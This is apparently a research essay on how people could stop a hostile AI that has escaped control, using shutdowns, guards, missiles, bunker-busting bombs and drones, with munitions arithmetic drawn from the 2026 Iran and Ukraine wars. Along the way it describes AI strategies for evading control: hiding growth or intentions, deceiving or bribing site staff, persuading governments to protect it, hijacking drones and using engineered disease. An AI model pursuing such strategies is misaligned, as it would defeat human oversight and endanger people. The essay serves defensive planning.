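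A deal can also fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of winning today and will have a 70 percent chance next year. If war would destroy the same 20 percent of the pot, the AI would accept as little as 24 percent now but could demand at least 56 percent in a year. People who see this coming have a reason to attack first, and an AI that expects them to do so has a reason to strike first or hide its growth. Some compromises would also shift the balance of power, because an AI that agreed to keep an off switch would become weaker and one that was allowed to improve itself would soon become stronger.

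Goldstein uses a second model to explain why a war would be hard to keep limited. Each side's payoff is 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without restraint. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does best by doing whatever it expects the other to do. Human enemies often settle on an obvious limit, such as a coast or a ban on nuclear weapons. A war with an AI may offer no such limit, so Goldstein suggests creating some. Examples include giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of AI hardware. An AI that accepted either would have to keep much of its hardware in known places, where bombers could find it if the agreement failed.

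One reader of Goldstein's introduction on LessWrong compared a hostile AI to a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. Another doubted that there would be a single human side and a single AI side. Goldstein replied that it is enough for one AI, or several acting together, to gain the power to compete with states. But divisions among people would give the AI more options. It could offer a government new weapons or medicines in return for protection, and that government might accept even if the deal was terrible for everyone else.

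### Governments that struck anyway

Governments might still order the strikes, because they have often destroyed valuable things when frightened enough, even when doing so caused great harm. In July 1940, the British navy attacked the fleet of France, Britain's ally until the previous month, to keep the ships out of German hands, killing nearly 1,300 French sailors. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, Allied commanders sent bombers to hit railways across occupied France, knowing this would kill thousands of the people they were trying to free.

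Legal doubts did not prevent strikes on civilian infrastructure in 2026 either. The arms researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that Iran's attack on Amazon's data centers was very likely unlawful, though Just Security found too little public information for a firm judgment. SMEX, a digital-rights group, cites reports that US and Israeli forces struck at least two data centers in Tehran. In July, Ukrainian drones hit two warehouses belonging to Russia's largest online retailer and killed eight employees. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the warehouses supplied parts for military drones. These governments' decisions were easier because they already knew whom they were fighting.

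An open attack by an AI would remove much of the doubt that had protected it. In the second turn of RAND's exercise, players in every run said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. This was only a game, and real governments would also worry that other states would exploit their distraction. RAND's players asked for ways to deter this. Still, it would be hard to keep calling the AI a useful business partner after it had killed many people. An AI that understood this would avoid open attacks for as long as it could, as Karnofsky and Roko expect.

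An AI would also find it harder to prevent every strike if more governments could order one. If ten countries could reach a site and the AI had a 90 percent chance of dissuading each of them, the chance that none would strike would be 35 percent. This assumes that the governments decide independently, but allies share intelligence and may rely on the same AI models. If the AI could deceive one of them, it might deceive several.

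Cooperation is a bigger problem when people need to remove nearly all the hardware. One determined government can bomb a site, but a single host that refuses to join a worldwide shutdown can keep many copies running. If China refused and every other country shut down its AI hardware, about a tenth of the world's compute would remain, enough for up to nine million copies on the earlier assumptions. An AI might therefore need only one protector to survive a worldwide shutdown, whereas stopping a single raid would require it to influence every government able to carry out that raid.

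### Tests with real officials

RAND plans to repeat the scenario, perhaps giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly. Leaving them unsure would be just as useful. Different groups could receive evidence that made an AI 60, 90 or 99 percent likely to be responsible, with the suspect data center in their own country, an allied country or a nuclear-armed rival. The results would show how sure officials need to be before striking in each location, and whether they would strike at all.

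Researchers could test persuasion in the same exercises. In half of the groups, an AI could contact the players and their advisers and try to talk them out of a strike. If those groups decided as quickly as the others and made similar choices, the survey results would look much less worrying. Another set of groups could also have their own AI to argue against the first.

A blind trial is needed to test how well investigators can attribute cyberattacks. Human hackers and AI agents would break into a test network, sometimes imitating each other, and investigators would try to work out who was behind each intrusion. If they usually got it right within a day, leaders would rarely have to choose between the incompatible responses that RAND's players favored. If they needed months, or were often confidently wrong, a government might bomb the wrong enemy before it considered striking the AI's data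 centers.

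## What each kind of weapon could do, and how many would be needed

A government's choice of what to send against a hostile AI depends mainly on who holds the AI's hardware. The choice therefore changes as the AI moves from borrowed servers to a defended base and then to its own industry.

| | Hosted stage | Protected stage | Self-sufficient stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and guards | Switch sites off and keep them off | Shut down captured sites | Shut down captured sites |
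| Aircraft and long-range missiles | Rarely needed | Destroy hardware and air defenses | Destroy factories faster than robots rebuild them |
| Tanks and infantry | Rarely needed | Take the base and hold it | Retake ground behind a screen of drones |
| Artillery and small drones | No task | Cover the assault | Destroy fighting machines in large numbers |
| Air defense | Protect power and water from hijacked drones | Stop retaliation by the AI's protectors | Stop daily raids by drones and missiles |

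### Switching sites off and keeping them off

At the hosted stage, an engineer can stop the machines by cutting their power and restart them the next morning if the alarm was false. By contrast, Amazon's bombed sites in the Gulf were still out of service after six months. Leaders unsure whom they are fighting can accept a day's outage far more easily than a ruined building, so they would probably order a shutdown sooner than a strike.

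Even if nobody fired a shot, soldiers would be needed to guard the sites, because an AI that had bribed or deceived a site's staff could get the power back on within the hour. Soldiers could also deliver a shutdown order by hand if the AI had got into the telephone network. Suppose that each large site needs 200 soldiers, working in shifts. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's latest count would need about 20,000. Another 380 sites of 50 megawatts, enough to hold the rest of the world's AI compute, would need 76,000. If that compute were instead spread over 3,800 sites of five megawatts, 76,000 soldiers would be enough for 20 at each. The US National Guard alone has more than 400,000 members, though each country would have to guard its own sites.

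The AI might respond with hijacked drones, as it did in RAND's Los Angeles scenario, so power stations and waterworks would need some air defense. The US military has a radar-controlled gun, C-RAM, that protects a single site well. But its shells fall back to the ground, which limits its use in populated areas, according to *Last Rounds?*, a study of American munitions by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

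A bomb is worth considering only once an AI's defenders can keep out both police and soldiers, and by then the AI has already begun to leave the hosted stage.

### How many weapons a campaign takes

Against a protected base, planners need to know how many weapons to send. If one weapon destroys its aimpoint with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent weapons all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A planner who wants at least one success with probability *P* therefore needs

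*n* = ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up to a whole number.

To illustrate the scale, we can assume 86 sites, the number Epoch AI was tracking in September 2026, with ten aimpoints each and a planner who wants to be 95 percent sure of destroying each aimpoint. These inputs are all illustrative, since most of the real sites are in countries where an engineer could switch them off, and the number of aimpoints is a guess.

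| Chance that one weapon succeeds | Weapons per aimpoint | Total for 860 aimpoints | Average total if crews check after each shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 1,720 | about 950 |
| 70% | 3 | 2,580 | about 1,200 |
| 50% | 5 | 4,300 | about 1,670 |
| 30% | 9 | 7,740 | about 2,750 |
| 10% | 29 | 24,940 | about 8,200 |

If jamming or hacking cuts the success rate from 70 to 30 percent, the attacker needs three times as many weapons. In the last column, crews fire one weapon at each aimpoint, check the result, and fire again only where it failed, up to the same maximum. This saves more than half the weapons in those two rows, but takes longer and works only if the pictures of the damage are genuine.

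The formula also sets a lower standard than it appears to, because it gives a 95 percent chance of destroying each aimpoint, not each site. The chance of destroying all ten aimpoints at a site would be only about 60 percent. Raising that to 95 percent takes five weapons per aimpoint at the higher success rate and 15 at the lower one, or 4,300 and 12,900 weapons in total. An attacker probably wouldn't need to destroy all ten to stop a data center. But these figures assume that weapons fail independently, and they may not, for instance if they all carry the same wrong coordinates.

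These totals are for one round of strikes. If the AI's protectors could repair the sites in six months, the attacker would need the same number again every six months.

### Stocks after the war with Iran

The United States has the best-documented stocks of long-range missiles, and it used a large part of them in 2026. Its forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the 39 days before the April ceasefire. They fired over 1,000 Tomahawks and about 1,100 JASSMs, stealthy cruise missiles launched from aircraft. The major munitions used in seven weeks cost $24 billion, according to *The Iran war drained U.S. missile stocks needed to deter China* (John, 2026).

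| Weapon | Approximate range | Cost | Stock before the war | Used against Iran | Recent US yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | 1,600 km | $2.6 million | over 3,100 | over 1,000 | under 200 made |
| JASSM | over 800 km | $2.6 million | about 3,300 | about 1,100 | nearly 500 bought |
| JDAM guided bomb | under 30 km | under $100,000 | large but unpublished | unpublished | over 30,000 kits bought at the peak |
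| 155 mm shell | 20 to 30 km | a few thousand dollars | unpublished | no major role | about 480,000 made at the 2025 rate |

The Tomahawk stock figure comes from CSIS estimates collected in Small Wars Journal's *Part 2* (2026). The JASSM stock figure is derived from CSIS's later finding that US forces had used about a third of the stock, reported in J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026). The production and purchase rates for both missiles come from *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, by the CSIS researcher Park.

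About 4,300 of the two missiles remain after subtracting what the war used, not counting deliveries since then. A campaign of 2,580 would use 60 percent of them, and one of 7,740 would need 3,440 more, or about five years of output at recent rates. Raytheon wants to raise Tomahawk production above 1,000 a year, which would shorten the wait to a little over two years once the factories reached that rate. No president would want to use the entire stock on an AI and leave none to deter human enemies.

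Boeing has built more than half a million JDAM guided-bomb kits since the late 1990s, though air forces have used many and allies have bought others. A JDAM can deliver the same 1,000-pound payload as a JASSM, and 7,740 of them would cost under $800 million, against about $20 billion for the same number of JASSMs. But an aircraft has to fly close to the target to drop a JDAM, and the defenders may shoot the aircraft down. Fletcher (2026), in *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows*, describes CSIS's concern that US forces may have to fall back on weapons with ranges under 300 miles.

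In the Iran campaign, air forces got around this by using long-range missiles heavily in the first few days, then switching to cheaper bombs as Iran's air defenses collapsed. Even if every Tomahawk and JASSM had hit a separate target, they would have hit only about 16 percent of the 13,000 targets. At the same share, the campaign of 7,740 weapons would need about 1,250 long-range missiles, which the United States has. This would work if the AI's host had defenses like Iran's. CSIS doubts that it would work against China, whose defenses would take much longer to wear down.

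Shells are plentiful but have a short range. In 2025 US factories made about 40,000 a month, so 7,740 was six days' output. At the accuracy assumed earlier for unguided shells at long range, an army would need 18 for a 95 percent chance of landing one within 50 meters of an aimpoint. That comes to about 15,500 for all 860 aimpoints, or 12 days' output. One shell also does far less damage than a 1,000-pound bomb, so the army would need many times that number to wreck the sites. It would first have to bring its guns within 30 kilometers of each site. Tanks, howitzers and shells played no major role against Iran, as CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* points out, because no army was there to use them.

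Attackers also need weapons for their own defense. By November US forces had used about two-thirds of their prewar Patriot interceptors, which shoot down missiles and aircraft. In July President Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran because of a shortage of interceptors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). A state that protected an AI could deter a strike the same way if it had more missiles than its enemies had interceptors.

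### What burial costs the attacker

An AI's protectors could also put its hardware underground. The best evidence of how this affects an attack comes from Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant under nearly 90 meters of rock. In June 2025 the United States attacked it with the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound bomb that only B-2 bombers carry in combat. The bomb can dig down about 60 meters before it explodes, according to Michigan Public (2025).

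The raid used 14 of these bombs, and 12 went to Fordow, six down each of two holes. Each bomb was meant to exploit the damage done by the one before it, so the whole series had to go well. The formula for weapons per aimpoint does not apply to such an attack because it assumes that each bomb is an independent attempt. The War Zone's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator’s Results From Iran Strike Will Inform Its Future* reports that one US officer and a colleague had studied this target for more than 15 years, watching the Iranians dig it out, which would be impossible for a base that an AI started digging last year.

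The United States was thought to have about 20 of the bombs before the raid, according to unofficial reports cited in Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Department of War signs $61.5 million Boeing contract* (2026). If that is right, the attack on one plant used more than half the stock. Ten such sites would have needed 120. The Air Force may have even fewer by now, since Army Recognition's *U.S. B-2 Bombers Hit Underground IRGC Command Bunker in Tehran* (2026) describes a press report that B-2s dropped more that April. Boeing's work on replacements will finish between September 2028 and May 2030, according to the contract notice on HigherGov.

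Officials then disagreed about what the bombs had achieved:

| Who | When | Judgment on Fordow or the wider program |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked early assessment | June 2025 | Entrance collapsed, underground structure not destroyed, program set back a few months |
| US Army account of the Pentagon's briefing | June 2025 | Site destroyed, program set back by years |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the UN's nuclear agency | June 2025 | Centrifuges no longer working, but "annihilated" is too strong |
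| Institute for Science and International Security | About five months later | Main sites largely destroyed, little significant activity since |

Fortune (2025) described the leaked assessment, and the U.S. Army's *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site* (2025) gives the contrary official view. Grossi argued that centrifuges spin so fast that the vibration alone must have wrecked them (Washington Examiner, *Centrifuges at Iran’s Fordow ‘no longer operational,’ Grossi says*). Servers are sturdier, so an explosion that ruined a hall of centrifuges might leave many chips usable. A later study by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that follows nuclear programs, supports the view that the raid worked. But the study took five months, and an AI could do a great deal in that time if people wrongly believed they had destroyed it.

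The attackers disagreed about whether the enriched uranium, about 400 kilograms of it, was still there. The leaked assessment suggested that Iran had moved some before the raid, while an Israeli official told Reuters that none had left. An AI's weights would be easier to move, since they fit on a portable drive or can be sent through a cable, so nobody could rule out a copy elsewhere.

Some sites are beyond the bomb's reach. The top US general told senators that the military did not use the GBU-57 on the tunnels at Isfahan because they were too deep, according to EurAsian Times' *Bunker Buster GBU-57 ‘Not Effective’ To Destroy Iran’s Nuclear Facility At Isfahan*. But tunnels make poor data centers. An enrichment hall needs modest power, while a base with 10,000 chips needs seven megawatts around the clock and has to release all of it as heat. If the attacker cut the base off from the outside,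 the chips would survive but stop working. Burial would therefore preserve the AI's hardware for later use more reliably than it would keep copies of the AI running.

### What tanks, guns and drones do in Ukraine

Soldiers who entered Fordow could have settled the argument about it in a day. At the protected stage, ground forces' job is to get inside, remove the hardware and stop anyone from rebuilding. The war in Ukraine shows how hard it has become for them to get there.

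First-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target through an onboard camera, now do most of the killing there. They reach about 30 kilometers, so they compete with artillery rather than missiles. The share of losses they caused rose from under 10 percent in 2022 to about 80 percent in 2025, according to a French study cited in The Public's *Reuters analytics*. For June 2026, Euromaidan Press (2026) put their share of Russian casualties at up to 90 percent. Russia launched 301,000 of them that month and Ukraine about 50 percent more. The casualty figures probably overstate the drones' share somewhat, since drones film their kills while analysts rarely see what a shell did, as Semafor notes.

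Tanks in Ukraine now mostly stay hidden. One Ukrainian crew near Kharkiv uses a captured T-72 as a fixed gun because driving in the open has become too risky. Jack Watling estimated in RUSI's *Europe and Ukraine* that drones caused two-thirds of the destruction of Russian tanks, vehicles and other hardware in 2024. Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, put the share at 75 percent in Odessa Journal.

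Artillery is no longer the main source of firepower in Ukraine, but it still has a role. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in February 2026 that drones supplied about 60 percent of the firepower along the front and artillery about 40 percent, according to UNITED24 Media. Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report* describes how the best Ukrainian units use the two together. Drones can follow a truck around a corner, but bad weather can ground small ones while guns keep firing.

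Machines are also taking over work on the ground. Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 7,000 missions in January 2026, including delivering supplies and evacuating the wounded, according to The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). President Zelensky has said his forces took one Russian position using drones alone.

An army attacking an AI's base would therefore want to know how many drones the defenders had. If they had few, tanks and infantry could take the site much as they would have in 2010. If they had thousands, the last 30 kilometers to the base could look like the Ukrainian front. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) describes a "grey zone" there in which a person may survive only minutes. Human armies need a trained pilot for most FPV drones, which limits how many they can fly at once. An AI would have no shortage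 of pilots. The attackers would have to send drones, guns and jammers ahead to use up the defenders' drones before tanks and infantry moved in.

### An enemy with no soldiers to exhaust

Ukraine's plan to win depends on Russia running short of people. Syrskyi wants his drone forces to inflict up to 50,000 casualties a month by the end of 2026, according to Forces News (2026). By Ferguson's figures, Russia loses about 35,000 soldiers a month and recruits about 29,000. At a net loss of 6,000 a month, a force of 700,000 would take almost ten years to disappear. Ukraine can hope for victory much earlier, because human armies usually give up long before all their soldiers are dead. Soldiers desert, their families protest, and governments begin to seek terms.

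Machines do none of this, so at the self-sufficient stage people would have to destroy them faster than the AI built them, and keep going until almost none remained. Suppose an AI has 100,000 fighting machines and makes 10,000 a month, while people destroy 15,000 a month. The force lasts 20 months, or ten if air strikes halve the output of its factories. If the AI doubles its output instead, the force grows by 5,000 a month and people lose, even though they still destroy 15,000 a month. Long-range weapons still matter at this stage because they can reach the factories.

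The most relevant evidence is Ukraine's record against equipment. Ferguson reports more than 800,000 successful Ukrainian drone strikes in 2025, about two-thirds of them on weapons, vehicles and buildings. In May 2026 alone, Ukraine reported hitting 180,000 targets of all kinds. The Bank of America forecast mentioned earlier suggests manufacturers may ship 90,000 humanoid robots in 2026. At its May rate, Ukraine could hit that many targets in about two weeks. The bank expects 1.2 million robots in 2030, so an AI that controlled the entire world's production could make 100,000 a month. An attacker that hit targets as fast as Ukraine might still keep up, though many hits do not destroy their target.

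The AI would probably fight with drones rather than humanoids. Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026 and Ukraine to make about 10 million, so anyone who controls a large electronics industry can produce drones faster than any army has ever destroyed vehicles. Nobody seriously disputes that drone production runs into the millions, though Ferguson is arguing that the US military is obsolete and bases some claims about the war on private remarks.

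Artillery would lose part of its value, since much of its effect comes from frightening people into staying under cover. Kostenko said that a 152 mm shell flying at you makes you reconsider going further, but a robot would keep going until a fragment disabled it. Wounding would also matter less, because a wounded soldier needs other people to carry and treat him, while a broken robot can be used for spare parts. But machines need charging, repair and a steady supply of components, and they cannot live off the land as some armies have.

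Human soldiers would also be at a disadvantage against machines, because they feel fear, need evacuation and take some 18 years to replace. People would want their own machines at the front, and Ferguson argues that only defenses run by AI could react in time to 10,000 AI-guided drones arriving at once. To use such defenses, people would need an AI they could trust while fighting a hostile one.

Air defense would be the largest expense unless it became much cheaper. Russia launched about 55,000 long-range attack drones at Ukraine in 2025, according to Sandboxx's *In 2025 Russia launched five times more drones against Ukraine* (2026). The American equivalent, LUCAS, costs $35,000, so 55,000 of them would cost about $1.9 billion. Shooting each one down with an AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that US forces have sometimes used against drones, would cost about $57 billion. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios*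 predicts that the AI would use engineered diseases as well as drones, and air defense could not stop a disease once it was spreading.

### What would be worth producing

At the hosted stage, more bombs and shells would add almost nothing. Governments would gain more from training crews to shut down large sites safely and buying cheap interceptors to guard power stations.

At the protected stage, better guidance would help more than extra missiles. Raising the success rate from 30 to 70 percent in the example saves 5,160 weapons per round, more than seven years of Tomahawk and JASSM output at recent rates. Interceptors are probably the next priority, since a government that cannot protect its own cities may not dare to attack. Long-range missiles are still necessary to open a path for aircraft carrying bombs. A few dozen more heavy penetrating bombs would let an air force attack many more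 buried sites, although it would need good intelligence on each one. More tanks would add little, because the United States already has over 4,000, including those in storage, and its main difficulty would be getting them to the base.

At the self-sufficient stage, people would need weapons that factories can turn out by the thousand every day, mainly FPV drones, shells, cheap interceptors and long-range drones. *New drones are giving Ukraine a battlefield advantage* (Ma, 2026) reports that Ukraine's long-range drones have badly damaged Russia's oil industry, so such drones can hurt fixed industrial sites deep inside a country. But their warheads are small. A LUCAS carries 40 pounds, so matching the payload of one JASSM would take 25 of them, which together would cost about a third as much. In December 2025, the Pentagon planned to produce 300,000 drones by 2027. Ukraine would make that many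 in 11 days if it reached its production target for 2026.

The United States has no office that could make all these choices together. According to John (2026), in *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran*, GAO found in November that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking the munitions it buys to those it needs. Even its large increase in shell production was a response to shortages, not part of such a plan.

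### How long the middle stage might last

All of this would be wasted if the protected stage lasted only a few weeks, as the narrow band argument implies.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* gives the shortest published guess for building the robot industry, about a year. Experienced companies usually need longer than that to build one advanced fab. An AI could save time by taking over existing fabs, but it would still need machines that can do everything their staff do. Cotra's and Lee's forecasts imply a longer wait, though they were about commercial progress, not a war. If an AI had acquired a base at the start of 2026, it would still need people for perhaps five to ten years on Cotra's view, and for more than twenty on Lee's. The wait would be longer under an embargo and shorter if there were a breakthrough in robotics.

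A stage lasting between one and twenty years is not short compared with most wars, but people can use only the part after they recognize the danger. If the stage lasted three years and the AI hid its intentions for the first two, people would have one year left.

Missile factories cannot fill new orders within a year. CSIS estimates that about 52 months pass between a US budget request and the delivery of the last missile it funds. The 785 Tomahawks in the current request should start arriving in March 2030. In a one-year war, the United States would fight with the 4,300 or so long-range missiles it has now, some 700 more from earlier orders, and whatever it could make quickly, such as drones. A new Ukrainian drone model can go from the front to the factory and back in as little as a week.

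The stage might also end less abruptly than the argument assumes, because an AI that no longer needed people would not immediately have a large industry. If it had only one or two fabs and its output doubled every two years, people would still have several years in which strikes could reduce that output faster than the AI could increase it. If its output doubled every three months, they would have to find and hit those fabs within weeks, using weapons bought years earlier for a different war.
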